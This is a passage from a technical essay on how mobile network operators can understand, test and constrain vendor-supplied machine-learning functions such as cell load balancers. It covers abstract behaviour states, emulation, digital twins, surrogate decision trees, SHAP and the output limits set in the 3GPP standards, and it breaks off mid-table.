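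The 3GPP proposal keeps the states and the restricted actions, but the operator selects the legal settings. In the patent, software works them out, for example from historical data on how well each setting met its targets, and one stated benefit is taking a significant amount of decision-making away from human operators. The proposal is therefore closer to the old fixed rules than the patents are, at least for the part the operator controls, which is probably what makes it readable.

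*Environment modeling and abstraction of network states for cognitive functions* (Mwanje, Schultz and Kajo, 2021), filed in 2018, describes how software could create the states in four steps. The software first condenses the measurements by removing noise and redundant information. It then assigns the result to one of a fixed number of internal states, which it has learned from earlier data. Next, it translates the internal state into levels on dimensions such as user mobility, cell load and energy consumption. Finally, it passes each automated function only the dimensions that function needs.

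The operator may choose the dimensions in this scheme, but the learned model determines the internal states. The purpose also differs from that of the 3GPP proposal. The states in the filing are meant to be "understandable to the different Cognitive Functions", so that several pieces of software share one view of the network. Every row of the 3GPP table needs a sentence stating what it means, and an engineer may not be able to write one for a grouping that works well for software.

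### When two contexts share a state

Any abstraction discards detail, which is a problem when that detail would have changed the decision. In the table above, "stadium event" covers every evening with far more load than usual. On some of these evenings, cell A is crowded and B is half empty, so moving phones to B helps. On others, the spectators' car park beside B fills up as well, so moving phones to B makes the crowding worse and the function should leave them where they are.

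Suppose the operator's selected action is a command to set the CIO for B to 6 dB during events. The invented numbers below show the change in average download speed across both cells, in megabits per second, compared with leaving the CIO at 0.

| Context within "stadium event" | Share of event evenings | Effect of 6 dB | Effect of 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell B has room | 70% | +2.0 | 0 |
| Cell B is full too | 30% | −3.0 | 0 |

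With one state for both contexts, the operator has to pick one action for all events. Choosing 6 dB gives an average gain of 0.7 × 2.0 − 0.3 × 3.0 = 0.5, so it looks better than doing nothing. If the vendor split the state in two, the operator could choose 6 dB for one and 0 dB for the other, which would raise the average gain by 0.9, to 0.7 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4.

The general comparison is between two quantities. Here p(c) is the share of time spent in context c, and v(c, a) is the value of action a in that context:

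One shared state: the largest value, over all actions a, of Σ p(c) · v(c, a)

Separate states: Σ p(c) · (the largest value of v(c, a) over all actions a)

The second quantity can never be smaller than the first, because the operator can still pick the same action in every state. The two are equal whenever a single action is best in every context. A good set of states therefore groups contexts by which action works best in them, so two evenings that look very different in the data can belong in the same state.

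A shared state can also become harmful without any visible change. In the example, the average gain falls to zero when cell B is full on 40% of event evenings. If a new car park beside B raises that share to 50%, the average becomes a loss of 0.5, although the state, its description and the operator's selection stay the same. The operator would find this only by checking the KPIs again.

This problem is smaller for permissions than for commands. If the operator allows up to 6 dB, a good load balancer can still stay at 0 when it finds B full. But the operator then relies on the function's hidden judgement to make the most important distinction, and the table doesn't show whether the function makes it.

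### Who draws the boundaries

Under the proposal, the vendor writes the list of candidate states, and the operator can only choose among the actions in it. If the vendor offers no state for "both cells full", the operator cannot create one. Under the use case, operators should be able to supply information about the behaviour they expect, but the proposed object has no place for operator-defined states.

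When software learns boundaries from data, a further difficulty is that common conditions tend to crowd out rare ones. K-means, one of the methods that the 2018 filing lists, divides data into groups so as to minimise the sum of the squared distances between the data points and their group averages. Suppose it has to divide 905 evenings into two states according to the load in cell A, which is 40% on 450 evenings, 60% on another 450 and 95% on the remaining five.

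| Division into two states (invented data) | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|
| 40% alone; 60% and 95% together | about 6,058 |
| 40% and 60% together; 95% alone | 90,000 |

K-means picks the first division, which separates two kinds of ordinary evening but does not separate out the five evenings that an engineer would most want to see. Later labelling cannot recover them, because the label depends only on the internal state. A third state would solve the problem here, but a real network has many more ordinary differences that could take up the available states. The filing cites work by two of its inventors and others on dividing network data into regions of equal volume, which would presumably leave more states for rare conditions.

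The boundaries between states may also move. Mwanje and colleagues say the software should be able to modify, split, merge and delete states during operation. That is sensible for a learning system, but an operator's permissions are attached to those states. If an update lowers the threshold for "stadium event" from 85% to 70% load, the 6 dB ceiling will start to apply on busy shopping days, even though the operator's table will look the same.

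### When the label is wrong

Even with well-chosen boundaries, the function can assign the wrong state and therefore the wrong permission. False alarms are a particular problem for rare states. Suppose that 1% of hours are event hours, and that the function correctly labels 95% of them but mislabels 2% of ordinary hours as events. In 10,000 hours, it would correctly label 95 event hours and mislabel 198 ordinary ones. About two thirds of the hours with the looser ceiling would then be ordinary, even though the function labels about 98% of all hours correctly.

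An operator can reduce this risk by granting looser permissions only in states that it can confirm independently. For example, stadiums publish their fixtures, so the operator could allow "up to 6 dB" only on match days, and only when the measurements also fit the state. The drawback is that the ordinary ceiling would still apply during an unannounced gathering.

The function's own actions can also change the state. Suppose "stadium event" begins when cell A is more than 85% full and ends when A falls below that level. At 88%, the function enters the state, raises the CIO for B to 6 dB and brings A down to 75%. The state then returns to normal, the CIO ceiling drops to 3 dB, phones move back and A climbs to 88% again. A vendor can prevent this cycle by setting a lower exit threshold, for example 65%, much as hysteresis keeps phones from switching back and forth between cells. An operator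 would need to know both thresholds to check this.

Real conditions may also fit two rows at once. If a neighbouring cell fails during a match, one row allows up to 6 dB and another requires a reset, and the proposal has no rule for which takes priority. Nokia's 2018 filing avoids this by treating load and other conditions as separate dimensions that vary independently, but the number of rows grows quickly. Three dimensions with four levels each make 64 combinations, which would use up every number from 0 to 63.

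The effect of some actions also depends on the state before them. "Freeze" in an emergency keeps the CIO at 0 dB if the evening was quiet, but at 6 dB if the emergency starts during a match. An operator that wanted the same setting in every emergency would have to choose the reset and accept the burst of handovers.

A mistaken state can have effects beyond that evening if the function learns from the data it receives. Nokia's patent *Controlling cognitive functions in a network* (2024), filed in 2019, addresses a related problem by dividing a function into learning, inference and action, which an operator can suspend separately. During a match, an operator could suspend learning so that unusual traffic doesn't distort the model, while the load balancer continues to set CIOs. The function also reports the live status of each part as enabled, degraded or failed, which the abstract-behaviour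 object doesn't do.

### What became of the proposal

The 3GPP study judged the solution feasible, as it did many of its other solutions. It based this judgement on the observation that one new object with two attributes can hold the candidate and applied states, which has little bearing on the problems above. The study reports no trial with a real function and no test of whether the table would help operators predict behaviour.

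3GPP appears not to have adopted the idea. The contents list of the specification, ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025), shows no use case for abstract behaviour under training, testing, emulation or deployment, or among the inference topics, which include configuration and the management of models in a live network. It does show counterparts to the three other use cases from the same clause of the study, which are all about choosing performance indicators for training. The data model could still contain an optional field that the contents list doesn't show, but it would be odd to keep the field without the use case that explains it.

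The study gives only a general reason for leaving use cases out. It had collected around 52 and recommended taking a subset into the Release 18 specification, based partly on their relevance to training, deployment and inference, and partly on whether a feasible solution existed. Abstract behaviour had a feasible solution, but its position in the document may have made it seem less relevant. Nokia had proposed it for a clause on performance management in general. A reorganisation in 2023 moved it under training, although nearly everything it describes happens while a function is running.

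Later work does not appear to have revived the proposal. Nokia's *Rel-19 pCR TR28.858 Update R19 continuation use cases* (2024) lists transfer learning, coordination between models and emulation among the Release 18 topics to continue, but not its own proposal on behaviour. The October 2024 draft of 3GPP's *Study on Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning (AI/ML) management Phase 2* (2024) has no entry for it either. The closest entries deal with models that underperform in live networks and with "local" explanations, a term that normally means explanations of individual outputs. An operator could use such an explanation to understand why the CIO went to 6 dB last night, but not to predict what will happen at the next match.

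NEC's *Revised Study on AI/ML management phase 3* (2025) sets out a plan for Release 20 that covers models' lifecycle, energy use, registration and discovery, and their relation to other management services. The plan doesn't mention abstract states or control of behaviour. Nine mobile operators, including Verizon, Deutsche Telekom and China Mobile, are among its supporters, so vendors' reluctance alone probably doesn't explain the omission. Operators may have had more urgent requests.

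Nokia and CATT's Release 20 proposal on monitoring and updating models keeps part of this idea in a narrower form. It would let the consumer set conditions, including thresholds on a model's behaviour, without prescribing how the producer implements the monitoring. An operator could, for instance, ask for a review whenever the load balancer holds a CIO at its maximum for more than an hour. Like the 2022 proposal, this keeps the internals hidden, but the operator receives alarms after the behaviour has occurred and has no list of states to consult in advance.

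An operator that wants such a list today would have to negotiate it with the vendor. The contract could also fill the gaps in the 3GPP version by requiring numerical thresholds for entering and leaving each state, a record of every state change, an order of priority for overlapping states, and notice before the vendor changes a threshold. If the vendor refuses, the operator can still define its own states and sort its logs by them. That would show how the load balancer behaved during past matches and outages, but it would not limit what the load balancer does during future ones.

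## Learning how a hidden function behaves by testing it

A log covers only situations that have already occurred. If no cell near A has ever failed during a match, the operator's records can't show what the load balancer would do then. To find out, the operator or the vendor can set up that situation in a test and record its output, without having to look inside the model.

Tests can run in four stages, each closer to normal operation than the one before.

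| Stage | What happens | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | The function controls a simulated network | Decisions and their simulated effects, even in rare situations | Differences between the simulation and the real network |
| Shadow running | The function receives live data, but nothing carries out its decisions | Decisions under real conditions | The effects of those decisions |
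| Live trial | The function controls a few real cells | Real effects in those cells | Other kinds of cell and other seasons |
| Staged rollout | The function takes over more cells in steps | Effects across many sites and between neighbours | Situations that don't arise during the rollout |

### Emulation

In an emulation, the simulated network supplies the function's inputs, applies its outputs and computes what happens next. A test on stored data, for which ETSI has separate requirements, omits the last step. The model processes a set of examples, and the report lists its output for each one. If the load balancer responds to one example with a CIO of 6 dB, the next example does not change. In an emulation, that response moves phones to cell B, and the next input shows cell A less crowded. An emulation can therefore reveal the kind of cycle described earlier, in which relieving the crowding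 brings it back.

Under the 3GPP specification, an operator can request emulation reports on a single model or on a whole inference function. It can also choose the emulation environment and set the scope, time and other parameters. For the load balancer, the scope might be cells A and B with their neighbours, and the time a match evening from 17:00 to 21:00. However, all three requirements on emulation use "should", so a vendor can skip them. The requirement to test a particular model on request uses "shall", which makes it mandatory.

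The specification notes that environments differ in scope and performance, but it doesn't list the kinds. Nokia's *Input to DraftCR TS28.105 update ML inference emulation* (2025) proposed listing four: a simulation, a digital twin, a test network, and the live network under constraints, such as during a maintenance window. It also proposed that each report identify the environment. The published requirements contain neither addition, so an operator should ask which environment was used. For example, a test during a maintenance window can confirm that the load balancer's settings reach real equipment. But these windows usually fall at night, when traffic is low, so the test can't show what happens when cell A is 90% full.

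Separate test environments are older than these requirements. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, included such an environment, called an ML sandbox, in its 2019 framework for future networks (Dandekar, 2021, *Towards Autonomic Orchestration of Machine Learning Pipelines in Future Networks*).

An operator should also find out whether the model was trained on a real or a simulated network. ETSI recommends that the producer disclose this for functions that use reinforcement learning, which means that they learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. If the vendor trained the load balancer in the same simulator later used to test it, a good result is weak evidence that it will work well on a real network, because the function may have learned to exploit the simulator's peculiarities.

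### How closely a digital twin matches the network

A network digital twin is a simulation kept up to date with live data. According to *Network Digital Twin for 6G and Beyond* (2025), it continuously receives measurements from base stations, phones and the links between them. 3GPP has specified a service for such twins. *Tutorial on Closed-Loop and Application-Aware Digital Twins for Future Wireless Networks* (2026) gives the example of an operator that wants to test an energy-saving policy without repeatedly adjusting the real network. The service producer creates the twin, synchronises it with the network, runs the simulation and reports the effects on energy efficiency, data rates and delay.

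The report can only be as accurate as the digital twin. In *oneTwin*, Zhang, Zhao and Liu (2026) compared a simulation with a public mobile network on a university campus. They matched the antennas, transmission power and other parameters as closely as they could, then measured signal strength on a drive around the campus. The simulated signal still differed from the measured one by an average of 7.81 dB, a factor of about six in power. The largest error was 46.96 dB, a factor of about 50,000.

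These errors are large for load balancing, where a CIO of 6 dB shifts the border between two cells considerably. Whether a phone switches cells depends on the difference between two signals, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. If the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, the difference would be wrong by about 11 dB on average. A twin with such errors can't reliably predict which cell a particular phone will use. It may predict the load of a whole cell better, because errors in opposite directions partly offset each other.

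Calibration narrows the gap between simulation and reality, but by varying amounts. *Automatic Network Planning with Digital Radio Twin* (2025) adjusted the simulated building materials to fit measurements from a drive test at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln. The mean squared error fell 9%, from about 125 to 114. Since this measure squares each error, the typical error fell by less than 5%. The paper attributes the remaining error to causes including the simulator's simplifications, its models of how radio waves travel, and noise in the circuits. Zhang and colleagues combined tuned materials with a neural network that keeps learning from live measurements. Their gap was 36% smaller than that of existing methods in conditions like those in the training data, and 58% smaller in unfamiliar ones.

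An operator can also leave the twin imperfect and correct its results. *How to Bridge the Sim-to-Real Gap in Digital Twin-Aided Telecommunication Networks* (Ruah, Sifaou and colleagues, 2025) evaluates prediction-powered inference, which uses a few real measurements to correct many simulated ones. The paper uses this method to train models, but it also works for test results. In an invented example, a twin simulates 1,000 evenings and predicts that the load balancer will raise download speeds by an average of 2.0 megabits per second. The operator has live results for 20 of those evenings. For these, the twin predicted an average gain of 2.1, but the real gain was 1.3, so the prediction was 0.8 too high. Subtracting 0.8 from 2.0 gives a corrected estimate of 1.2 for all 1,000 evenings. If the 20 evenings aren't typical of the rest, the correction will be wrong.

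The twin's measured error can also serve as a safety margin. *OpenTwin* (2026) describes a system that approves a setting only if the predicted data rate stays above a minimum after allowing for the twin's error. On a test bench with real radio hardware, the error range was 11% and the minimum was 30 megabits per second. The system approved signal reductions of up to 30 dB and rejected reductions of 35 and 40 dB. When the researchers applied the rejected settings, the data rate fell below the minimum at 40 dB but stayed just above it at 35 dB. The system had rejected 35 dB unnecessarily because the twin's prediction of the data rate was about 11% too low. It approved no harmful setting, though the test covered only a few settings.

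### Shadow running

In shadow running, the load balancer receives the real measurements from cells A and B and outputs CIO values, but the existing rule still controls the network. ETSI describes a similar arrangement in which the producer can evaluate an output even when the consumer doesn't act on it.

The operator gets a list of cases where the new function and the old rule disagree. For instance, they might choose the same CIO in 600 of the 672 hours in a four-week period. Engineers could then examine the other 72 hours and might find that most fall on match evenings. Customers notice nothing as long as none of the function's outputs take effect, which the operator checks in its configuration log.

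But the network doesn't react to decisions that nobody carries out. At 18:00 the function outputs a CIO of 6 dB. The old rule leaves the setting at 0, so cell A is still 88% full at 18:15 and the function outputs 6 dB again. If the 6 dB had been applied, cell A might have fallen to 75% and the function might have chosen a lower value. From the second decision onwards, the shadow record can differ from what would have happened in live operation.

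Shadow running differs more from live running when the function outputs changes instead of values. If the load balancer outputs "raise the CIO by 1 dB" every 15 minutes for two hours, the recorded changes add up to 8 dB. A live function would probably have stopped earlier, once the crowding eased. Shadow running is therefore better for checking individual decisions than a whole evening of them.

### Live trials and staged rollout

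A live trial can use the cluster test described earlier, in which the operator switches the function on and off on random days. The choice of cells matters as much as the calculation. A good trial would include some of the cells where the function and the old rule disagreed during shadow running. A trial on five quiet suburban cells would be safe but would reveal little about how the function behaves on match evenings.

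The 3GPP specification supports gradual expansion. It requires that an operator be able to request that a model be loaded into one or more inference functions and to control the loading, for example by suspending or cancelling it. In ETSI's use case, the operator also needs to be able to manage each loaded copy individually. An operator could therefore install the load balancer at 40 base stations, activate it at five, and activate the rest later.

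The order in which cells get the new function affects what the operator learns. Ping-pong handovers between A and B depend on the CIOs of both cells, so a trial may miss them if only one cell has the function. If the operator picks 10% of cells at random, both cells have the function in only about 1% of neighbouring pairs (0.1 × 0.1), rising to 25% when half the cells have it. A problem between neighbours could therefore go almost undetected until late in the rollout, whereas activating whole clusters of neighbouring cells would expose it in the first step.

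### Fitting a readable model to the results

The stages above all produce pairs of inputs and outputs, such as "A 88% full, B 45% full, CIO 6 dB". A thousand such pairs are hard to read, so an operator can summarise them with a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the function. A common choice is a small decision tree, which reaches its answer through a few yes-or-no questions.

1. The operator collects pairs that cover the conditions it cares about.
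2. It sets some of them aside.
3. Software fits a small tree to the rest.
4. The operator runs the tree on the pairs it set aside and counts how often the tree and the function agree. This share is the tree's fidelity.

In the invented example below, the load balancer sets cell B's CIO to 0, 3 or 6 dB once an hour. The operator fits a tree with three branches to 50 days of these decisions, then checks it on the 1,200 decisions from the next 50 days.

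| Branch of the tree | Tree's CIO | Decisions | Function agrees | Function's other choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at most 70% full | 0 dB | 900 | 895 | 3 dB in 5 cases |
| A above 70%, B at least 60% full | 0 dB | 100 | 95 | 3 dB in 5 cases |
| A above 70%, B below 60% full | 3 dB | 200 | 150 | 6 dB in 50 cases |
| All | | 1,200 | 1,140 (95%) | |

The tree predicts that the function sets 3 dB when A is crowded and B has room, and 0 otherwise. It agrees with the function 95% of the time, but its errors are concentrated in the busiest hour.

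| Time of day | Decisions | Tree and function agree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 to 19:00 | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| All other hours | 1,150 | 1,135 | 98.7% |

Between 18:00 and 19:00 the function chose 6 dB on 45 of the 50 days. The phone in the first example moves to B only if the CIO exceeds 4 dB, so an engineer relying on the tree would expect it to stay in A when the function moves it to B. The tree has this flaw because it has only three branches, and using one to separate the cases where B is full matches more of the function's decisions than using it to separate the 50 cases of 6 dB. A fourth branch, for A above 85% and B below 60%, could raise the tree's fidelity to about 99%.

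An operator can look for such failures in several ways without knowing in advance where they are:

- **Compare with a trivial rule.** The function chose 0 dB in 990 of the 1,200 cases, so a "tree" that always gives 0 dB would already agree 82.5% of the time.
- **Check each setting separately.** The three-branch tree never gives 6 dB, so it misses all 50 of those decisions.
- **Weight by traffic.** If the busiest hour carries 10% of the day's traffic, the weighted fidelity is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 98.7%, or about 90%.

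A tree can also agree with the function for the wrong reason. The load balancer might respond to the time of day, while the tree uses the load in cell A, which rises every evening. Because the two coincide in the log, it can't show which one the function uses. In an emulation, the operator can set cell A to 88% full at three in the morning. If the CIO stays at 0, load alone doesn't explain the function's behaviour.

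### Which inputs influenced a decision

While a surrogate tree describes general behaviour, feature attribution divides a single output among the inputs that led to it. The best-known method is SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, a game-theory method for sharing credit.

Suppose the operator wants to know why the load balancer set the CIO to 6 dB with A at 88% and B at 45%. The operator takes an ordinary hour as a reference, with A at 50%, B at 65% and the CIO at 0. It then changes the inputs one at a time from the reference values to the actual ones, and records the function's output after each change. It repeats this for every possible order of the inputs and averages the change in output from each input.

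| Order of the changes | Effect of A's load | Effect of B's load |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0 dB | +6 dB |
| B first, then A | +6 dB | 0 dB |
| Average | +3 dB | +3 dB |

The averages always add up to the difference between the two outputs, here 6 dB, but they are easy to misread. An engineer might conclude that a crowded cell A changes the output by 3 dB on its own, when it has no effect unless B also has room. The averages also depend on the reference hour. If B had also been at 45% in that hour, all 6 dB would be attributed to cell A.

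The number of combinations doubles with each added input. Two inputs need four queries and ten need 1,024, so SHAP software usually tests only a sample of them. Some combinations may never occur in practice, such as a cell that is 88% full with as few users as it usually has at four in the morning. The function's output for such a case may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

The methods differ in the access they need. An operator can fit a surrogate tree to an ordinary log. SHAP in its general form and LIME, which fits a simple model around one decision, require querying the function with altered inputs. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation trace an output backwards through the layers of a neural network, so they need the model itself, and an operator with only black-box access can't use them.

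An operator may need the vendor's help even to query a model. The 3GPP specification describes a test report that gives the model's output for every example, which would amount to answering queries. But none of its seven testing requirements lets the operator supply the examples, and the binding requirement on reports covers only the model's performance. An operator that wants to use SHAP should put query access to a test copy of the model in the contract.

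### What studies of radio network functions found

Researchers have tested few of these methods on radio networks. *BRAIN* (2026) finds very little wireless research on explaining reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) divides the existing work into explaining a trained function's actions, using explanations during training, and building readable models from the start. An operator can do only the first without the vendor's cooperation. The survey adds that explanations must be produced as fast as the function acts. That is easy if a load balancer acts every 15 minutes, but hard if it acts several times a second.

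*EXPLORA* (Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues, 2023) studied functions that divide a base station's capacity among high-speed data, messages from many small devices, and traffic that needs a fast response. Each function also chooses the order in which to serve users. The tests ran on Colosseum, a large network emulator, with seven base stations and 42 phones in a layout based on Rome.

Two standard tools did badly. Across six configurations, an ensemble of decision trees predicted between 19% and 59% of the functions' choices. SHAP took 26 hours for experiments with four or more users. A separate component also compressed the measurements before the function received them, so an engineer using either tool would learn that "compressed input 2" mattered, which is little help. An operator outside the function would have to fit its tree to the raw measurements, and how well that would work is unknown.

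EXPLORA instead records which KPI values followed each action and how often one action followed another, then summarises the changes in a small tree. This took 2.3 seconds on average. The researchers were surprised to find that one function reduced data rates by changing how capacity was divided while keeping the order of service. Comparing EXPLORA's time with SHAP's 26 hours overstates the advantage, because SHAP estimates how much each input contributed to a choice, while EXPLORA describes what tends to happen after it.

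*SymbXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, 2025) shortened such descriptions by replacing numbers with coarse terms, for example "data rate constant, in the highest quarter". For the same type of function, this reduced the number of possible actions in the description from 31,752 to 180. The researchers compared a version of the function trained to favour high-speed data with one trained to favour fast responses. The second version handled fast-response traffic only slightly better than the first, so they concluded that changing the weights in the training goal had not been enough. This is useful for an operator to know before paying a vendor for a version with different priorities.

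Because the terms are coarse, CIO values of 3 and 5 dB might fall into the same category, although only 5 dB moves the phone in the first example. The researchers also judged their explanations by how compact and clear they were, which isn't evidence that the explanations predict what the function does. There is some indirect evidence that they do, because the function's median score rose by about 12% when the researchers used the records to replace weak actions with better ones from similar past situations. Fiandrino and colleagues did something similar and raised the median data rate by 4%.

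Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Ericsson, measured fidelity directly in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*. Their function tilted antennas up or down by one degree, or left them alone, in a simulated network with seven base stations and 10,000 phones. Their method took about 10,000 logged steps, sorted each measurement into levels such as "low" and "medium", grouped similar situations and wrote a rule for each common one. They then let the rules control the antennas in place of the function.

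| What controlled the antennas | Agreement with the function | Score (maximum 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with six levels per measurement | 80.2% | 10.10 |
| Rules with two levels per measurement | 70.4% | 10.88 |
| The function itself | | 11.08 |

The rules that were better at imitating the function were slightly worse at controlling the antennas. The differences in score are small and may be partly chance, but they suggest that an operator should measure fidelity and performance separately. In another of the study's tasks, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, the rules agreed with the function in about 73% of decisions but averaged only 17% of the best score, because a few wrong moves at critical moments were enough to drop the pole. Mistakes usually matter less in load balancing, because the system can correct a poor CIO in the next round.

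The method also favours common situations. Within each group, the researchers kept the most frequent conditions until they covered 70% of the cases, because keeping all of them lowered the average fidelity. That is reasonable for a general summary, but it could leave the busiest hour out of a description of the load balancer. An operator could avoid this by fitting separate rules to busy hours.

All three methods work from recorded inputs and actions, so an operator that can log the right measurements could apply them to a hidden function. However, the evidence comes from simulators and an emulator, and none of the functions studied balanced load between cells. The studies also did not test whether reading a function's description helped engineers predict its behavior.

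### Retesting after the function changes

Test results apply only to the version of the function that the operator tested. According to ETSI, a function may download a new version of its model or learn new behaviour while it runs. Either change can quickly make the operator's tree wrong.

The specification recommends that the producer tell the operator when a new version is available, what improvement to expect and, later, what improvement it achieved. The operator should also be able to request a particular version, limit how often updates occur, and suspend or cancel them. If a producer loads models on its own initiative, the specification requires it to let the operator set a policy for loading them. ETSI's examples are a minimum test score for the new model, a performance threshold for the current one and a schedule of permitted times.

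An operator could use these provisions to make retesting routine:

1. The loading policy allows new versions only on Tuesday nights, and only above a minimum test score.
2. The update notice prompts the operator to run a fixed set of test situations on the new version in an emulator.
3. The operator compares the outputs with those of the old version.
4. If important decisions have changed, it repeats shadow running or a live trial for those situations.
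5. It fits a new tree and stores it under the new version number.

An operator might test the old and new load balancers on the same 1,000 situations, in 100 of which cell A is more than 85% full. The two might choose different CIOs in 70 situations, 60 of which are among the 100 crowded ones. Only 7% of all decisions would have changed, but 60% of those made when cell A is crowded would have. The vendor's notice might report only a 2% improvement in performance. Requiring a minimum test score wouldn't reveal the change either, because two models with the same score can make very different decisions. ETSI's listed policies are only examples, so an operator could also ask for a limit on the share of decisions that change.

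The version record should include the version's date, the inference function it is for and its deployment environment, so that the operator can match each tree to the right model. If an earlier version returns to service, its old tree should still describe its decisions, but the effects measured earlier may no longer apply because the network may have changed.

One load balancer may also use several models. ETSI allows a producer, within the loading policy, to load different models for different traffic patterns or times of day. A separate evening model could also explain why a tree fails between 18:00 and 19:00. The operator should record which model version made each decision and fit a separate tree to each model.

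Functions that keep learning are harder to test because they may change a little every day without a new version number. Zhao, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *inRAN*, argue that explanations after the fact suit fixed models and become inconsistent as a model learns. They have an interest in this argument because they present a model that is readable by design. The argument is probably too strong for functions that learn slowly. An operator could refit a small tree every night, but it can't repeat a live trial that quickly. Four weeks of switching the load balancer on and off would give an average over many slightly different functions. Suspending learning during the trial would be better, if the vendor allows it.

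Between tests, the operator can keep comparing the function's decisions with those of its tree. If the tree's fidelity is 95%, the operator should expect about 10 disagreements in 200 decisions, with a standard deviation of 3.1 if the decisions are independent. Twenty disagreements would be 3.2 standard deviations above that, which is a good reason to retest. The function may have changed, but unusual traffic could cause the same increase, since the tree is unreliable when cell A is very crowded. Running the fixed test set again would separate the two explanations. Because the test inputs are identical each time, any changed output must come from a change in the function, provided that its decisions don't depend on chance or earlier inputs.

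## Configuring a hidden function with limits, goals and policies

If tests show that the load balancer moves too many phones on match evenings, the operator needs a way to change this without access to the model. 3GPP's *Management and orchestration; Self-Organizing Networks (SON) for 5G networks* (2024), the specification for automated functions in the radio network, standardises settings such as targets and permitted ranges but leaves the algorithm to the vendor. ETSI's specification for ML adds controls over where a model runs and how the vendor trains it.

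| What the operator sets | Load-balancing example | What the function still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Add the stadium's fixture list | How much weight the list gets |
| Range and rate of outputs | CIO of at most 3 dB, changed at most every 15 minutes | Any value within the range |
| Goal | Keep cell A below 80% full | Which settings achieve this |
| Place and time | Run only in cells A and B | What to do there |
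| Training | Include match evenings in the data | What the model learns from them |

### Changing the input data

Most of the load balancer's inputs are counters from the operator's own network, so the operator can add, remove or alter them. With a fixture list, the load balancer could raise the CIO before a match crowd arrives, but only if the vendor built the model to accept that input.

Altering an existing input is riskier. Suppose the function starts moving phones when cell A is 70% full, and the operator would prefer 80%. The operator could achieve this by subtracting ten points from the reported load. But if the function keeps learning, it will associate the slow downloads of an 80% full cell with a load of 70%. Any forecast or drift test that uses the altered figure will also be wrong.

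Missing data can have a similar effect by accident. If cell B's counter fails and the software fills the gap with zeros, the load balancer will treat B as empty and send phones there. The operator should therefore agree with the vendor on how to mark a missing value.

The standards offer little help with changing a model's inputs. In ETSI's published data model, the consumer can write an AI model's expected context, which refers to the entities that supply its data. However, the reference is marked read-only, so it is unclear whether an operator can change a data source this way.

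### Limiting the range and rate of outputs

3GPP's controls for load balancing mostly concern the handover trigger, the threshold at which a cell starts to prepare a handover. The trigger corresponds to the CIO in the running example, though an operator should check how its vendor converts between the two.

| Control | Name in the data model | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Load balancing on or off | dlboControl | On, off |
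| Lower limit on the trigger | maximumDeviationHoTriggerLow | −10 to +10 dB |
| Upper limit on the trigger | maximumDeviationHoTriggerHigh | −10 to +10 dB |
| Minimum time between changes | minimumTimeBetweenHoTriggerChange | 0 seconds to 7 days |
| Load balancing towards a particular neighbour | isMLBAllowed | True, false |

The names come from TS 28.541, 3GPP's data model for network equipment. A draft amendment to it, *Rel 17 Draft CR 28.541 Correct maximumDeviationHoTrigger for D LBO*, marks the first four controls as mandatory and writable. *Rel 17 CR 28.541 Correct handover trigger* does the same for the handover function, whose on/off switch is called dmroControl. The 2024 specification is weaker because it uses "should" in its requirement that an operator can set these ranges.

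According to TS 38.300, 3GPP's description of the radio network, the limits on the handover function are relative to a default value that the operator's management system assigns. 3GPP defines the load-balancing limits the same way, and both are in steps of half a decibel. To cap the CIO at 3 dB when the default is 0, an operator would therefore enter 6. If an engineer later changed the default to 2 dB, the same entry would allow a CIO of up to 5 dB.

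That difference matters for the phone in the first example, which moves to B only if the CIO exceeds 4 dB. A true cap of 3 dB keeps the phone in A, but A then stays busier, as in this invented example.

| CIO for cell B | Phones that qualify to move from A to B | Cell A | Cell B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | B more than 3 dB stronger | 88% full | 45% full |
| 3 dB | B stronger than A | 83% full | 51% full |
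| 6 dB | B stronger, or less than 3 dB weaker | 75% full | 63% full |

An operator can estimate this effect from the log before setting the cap. Of the 1,200 decisions used earlier to check the surrogate tree, 50 set the CIO to 6 dB. A 3 dB cap would have changed only those 50, or 4% of the total, but they included 90% of the decisions made between 18:00 and 19:00, when cell A most needed relief.

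With the settings in the first example, the cap also prevents ping-pong between A and B, regardless of how the model works. Ping-pong would require the two cells' CIOs for each other to add up to more than 6 dB, which is impossible if neither can exceed 3 dB.

Separate lower and upper limits allow a better compromise. The draft amendment for load balancing shows them next to an older control with a single maximum deviation, which presumably applied equally in both directions. With separate limits, the operator can let A set B's CIO from 0 to 6 dB, while B can set A's CIO only from −6 to 0 dB. The sum still can't exceed 6 dB, and the phone can move to B when A is crowded, but B has less scope to send phones to A when B is crowded.

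Both cells may also have to accept a change to the handover trigger. 3GPP describes a procedure in which the overloaded cell sends its neighbour the reason for the change and the proposed shift from the current setting. An operator that widens the range in one cell should therefore check the other cell's range too, especially if the two come from different vendors.

The minimum time between changes limits how often the trigger can move, but not how far. According to 3GPP, it is meant to control the algorithm's stability and convergence. A load balancer that raises the CIO by 1 dB at a time needs five changes to get from 0 to 5 dB. It gets there one hour after the first change if the minimum is 15 minutes, but four hours after if the minimum is one hour, by which time the match is over. It would then lower the CIO just as slowly.

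3GPP's definition of this limit for load balancing appears to contain a copying error. It defines the limit as the time between changes "performed by MRO", which is the handover function. A vendor that followed the text literally might not apply the limit to the load balancer's own changes, so this is worth testing.

Permission for each neighbour is simpler. For instance, an operator could forbid load balancing towards a small cell that serves a hospital. The function would then have fewer cells to send phones to, and B might fill up sooner.

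### When the function does not know about a limit

The function may take a limit into account when choosing a setting, or separate software may afterwards reduce any setting that exceeds it. Both methods keep the CIO at or below 3 dB, but the results can differ.

Suppose cell A has a second neighbour, C, which is somewhat fuller than B. Without a limit, the load balancer would send phones only to B.

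| Limit on B's CIO (invented numbers) | CIO for B | CIO for C | Cell A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 dB | 0 dB | 75% full |
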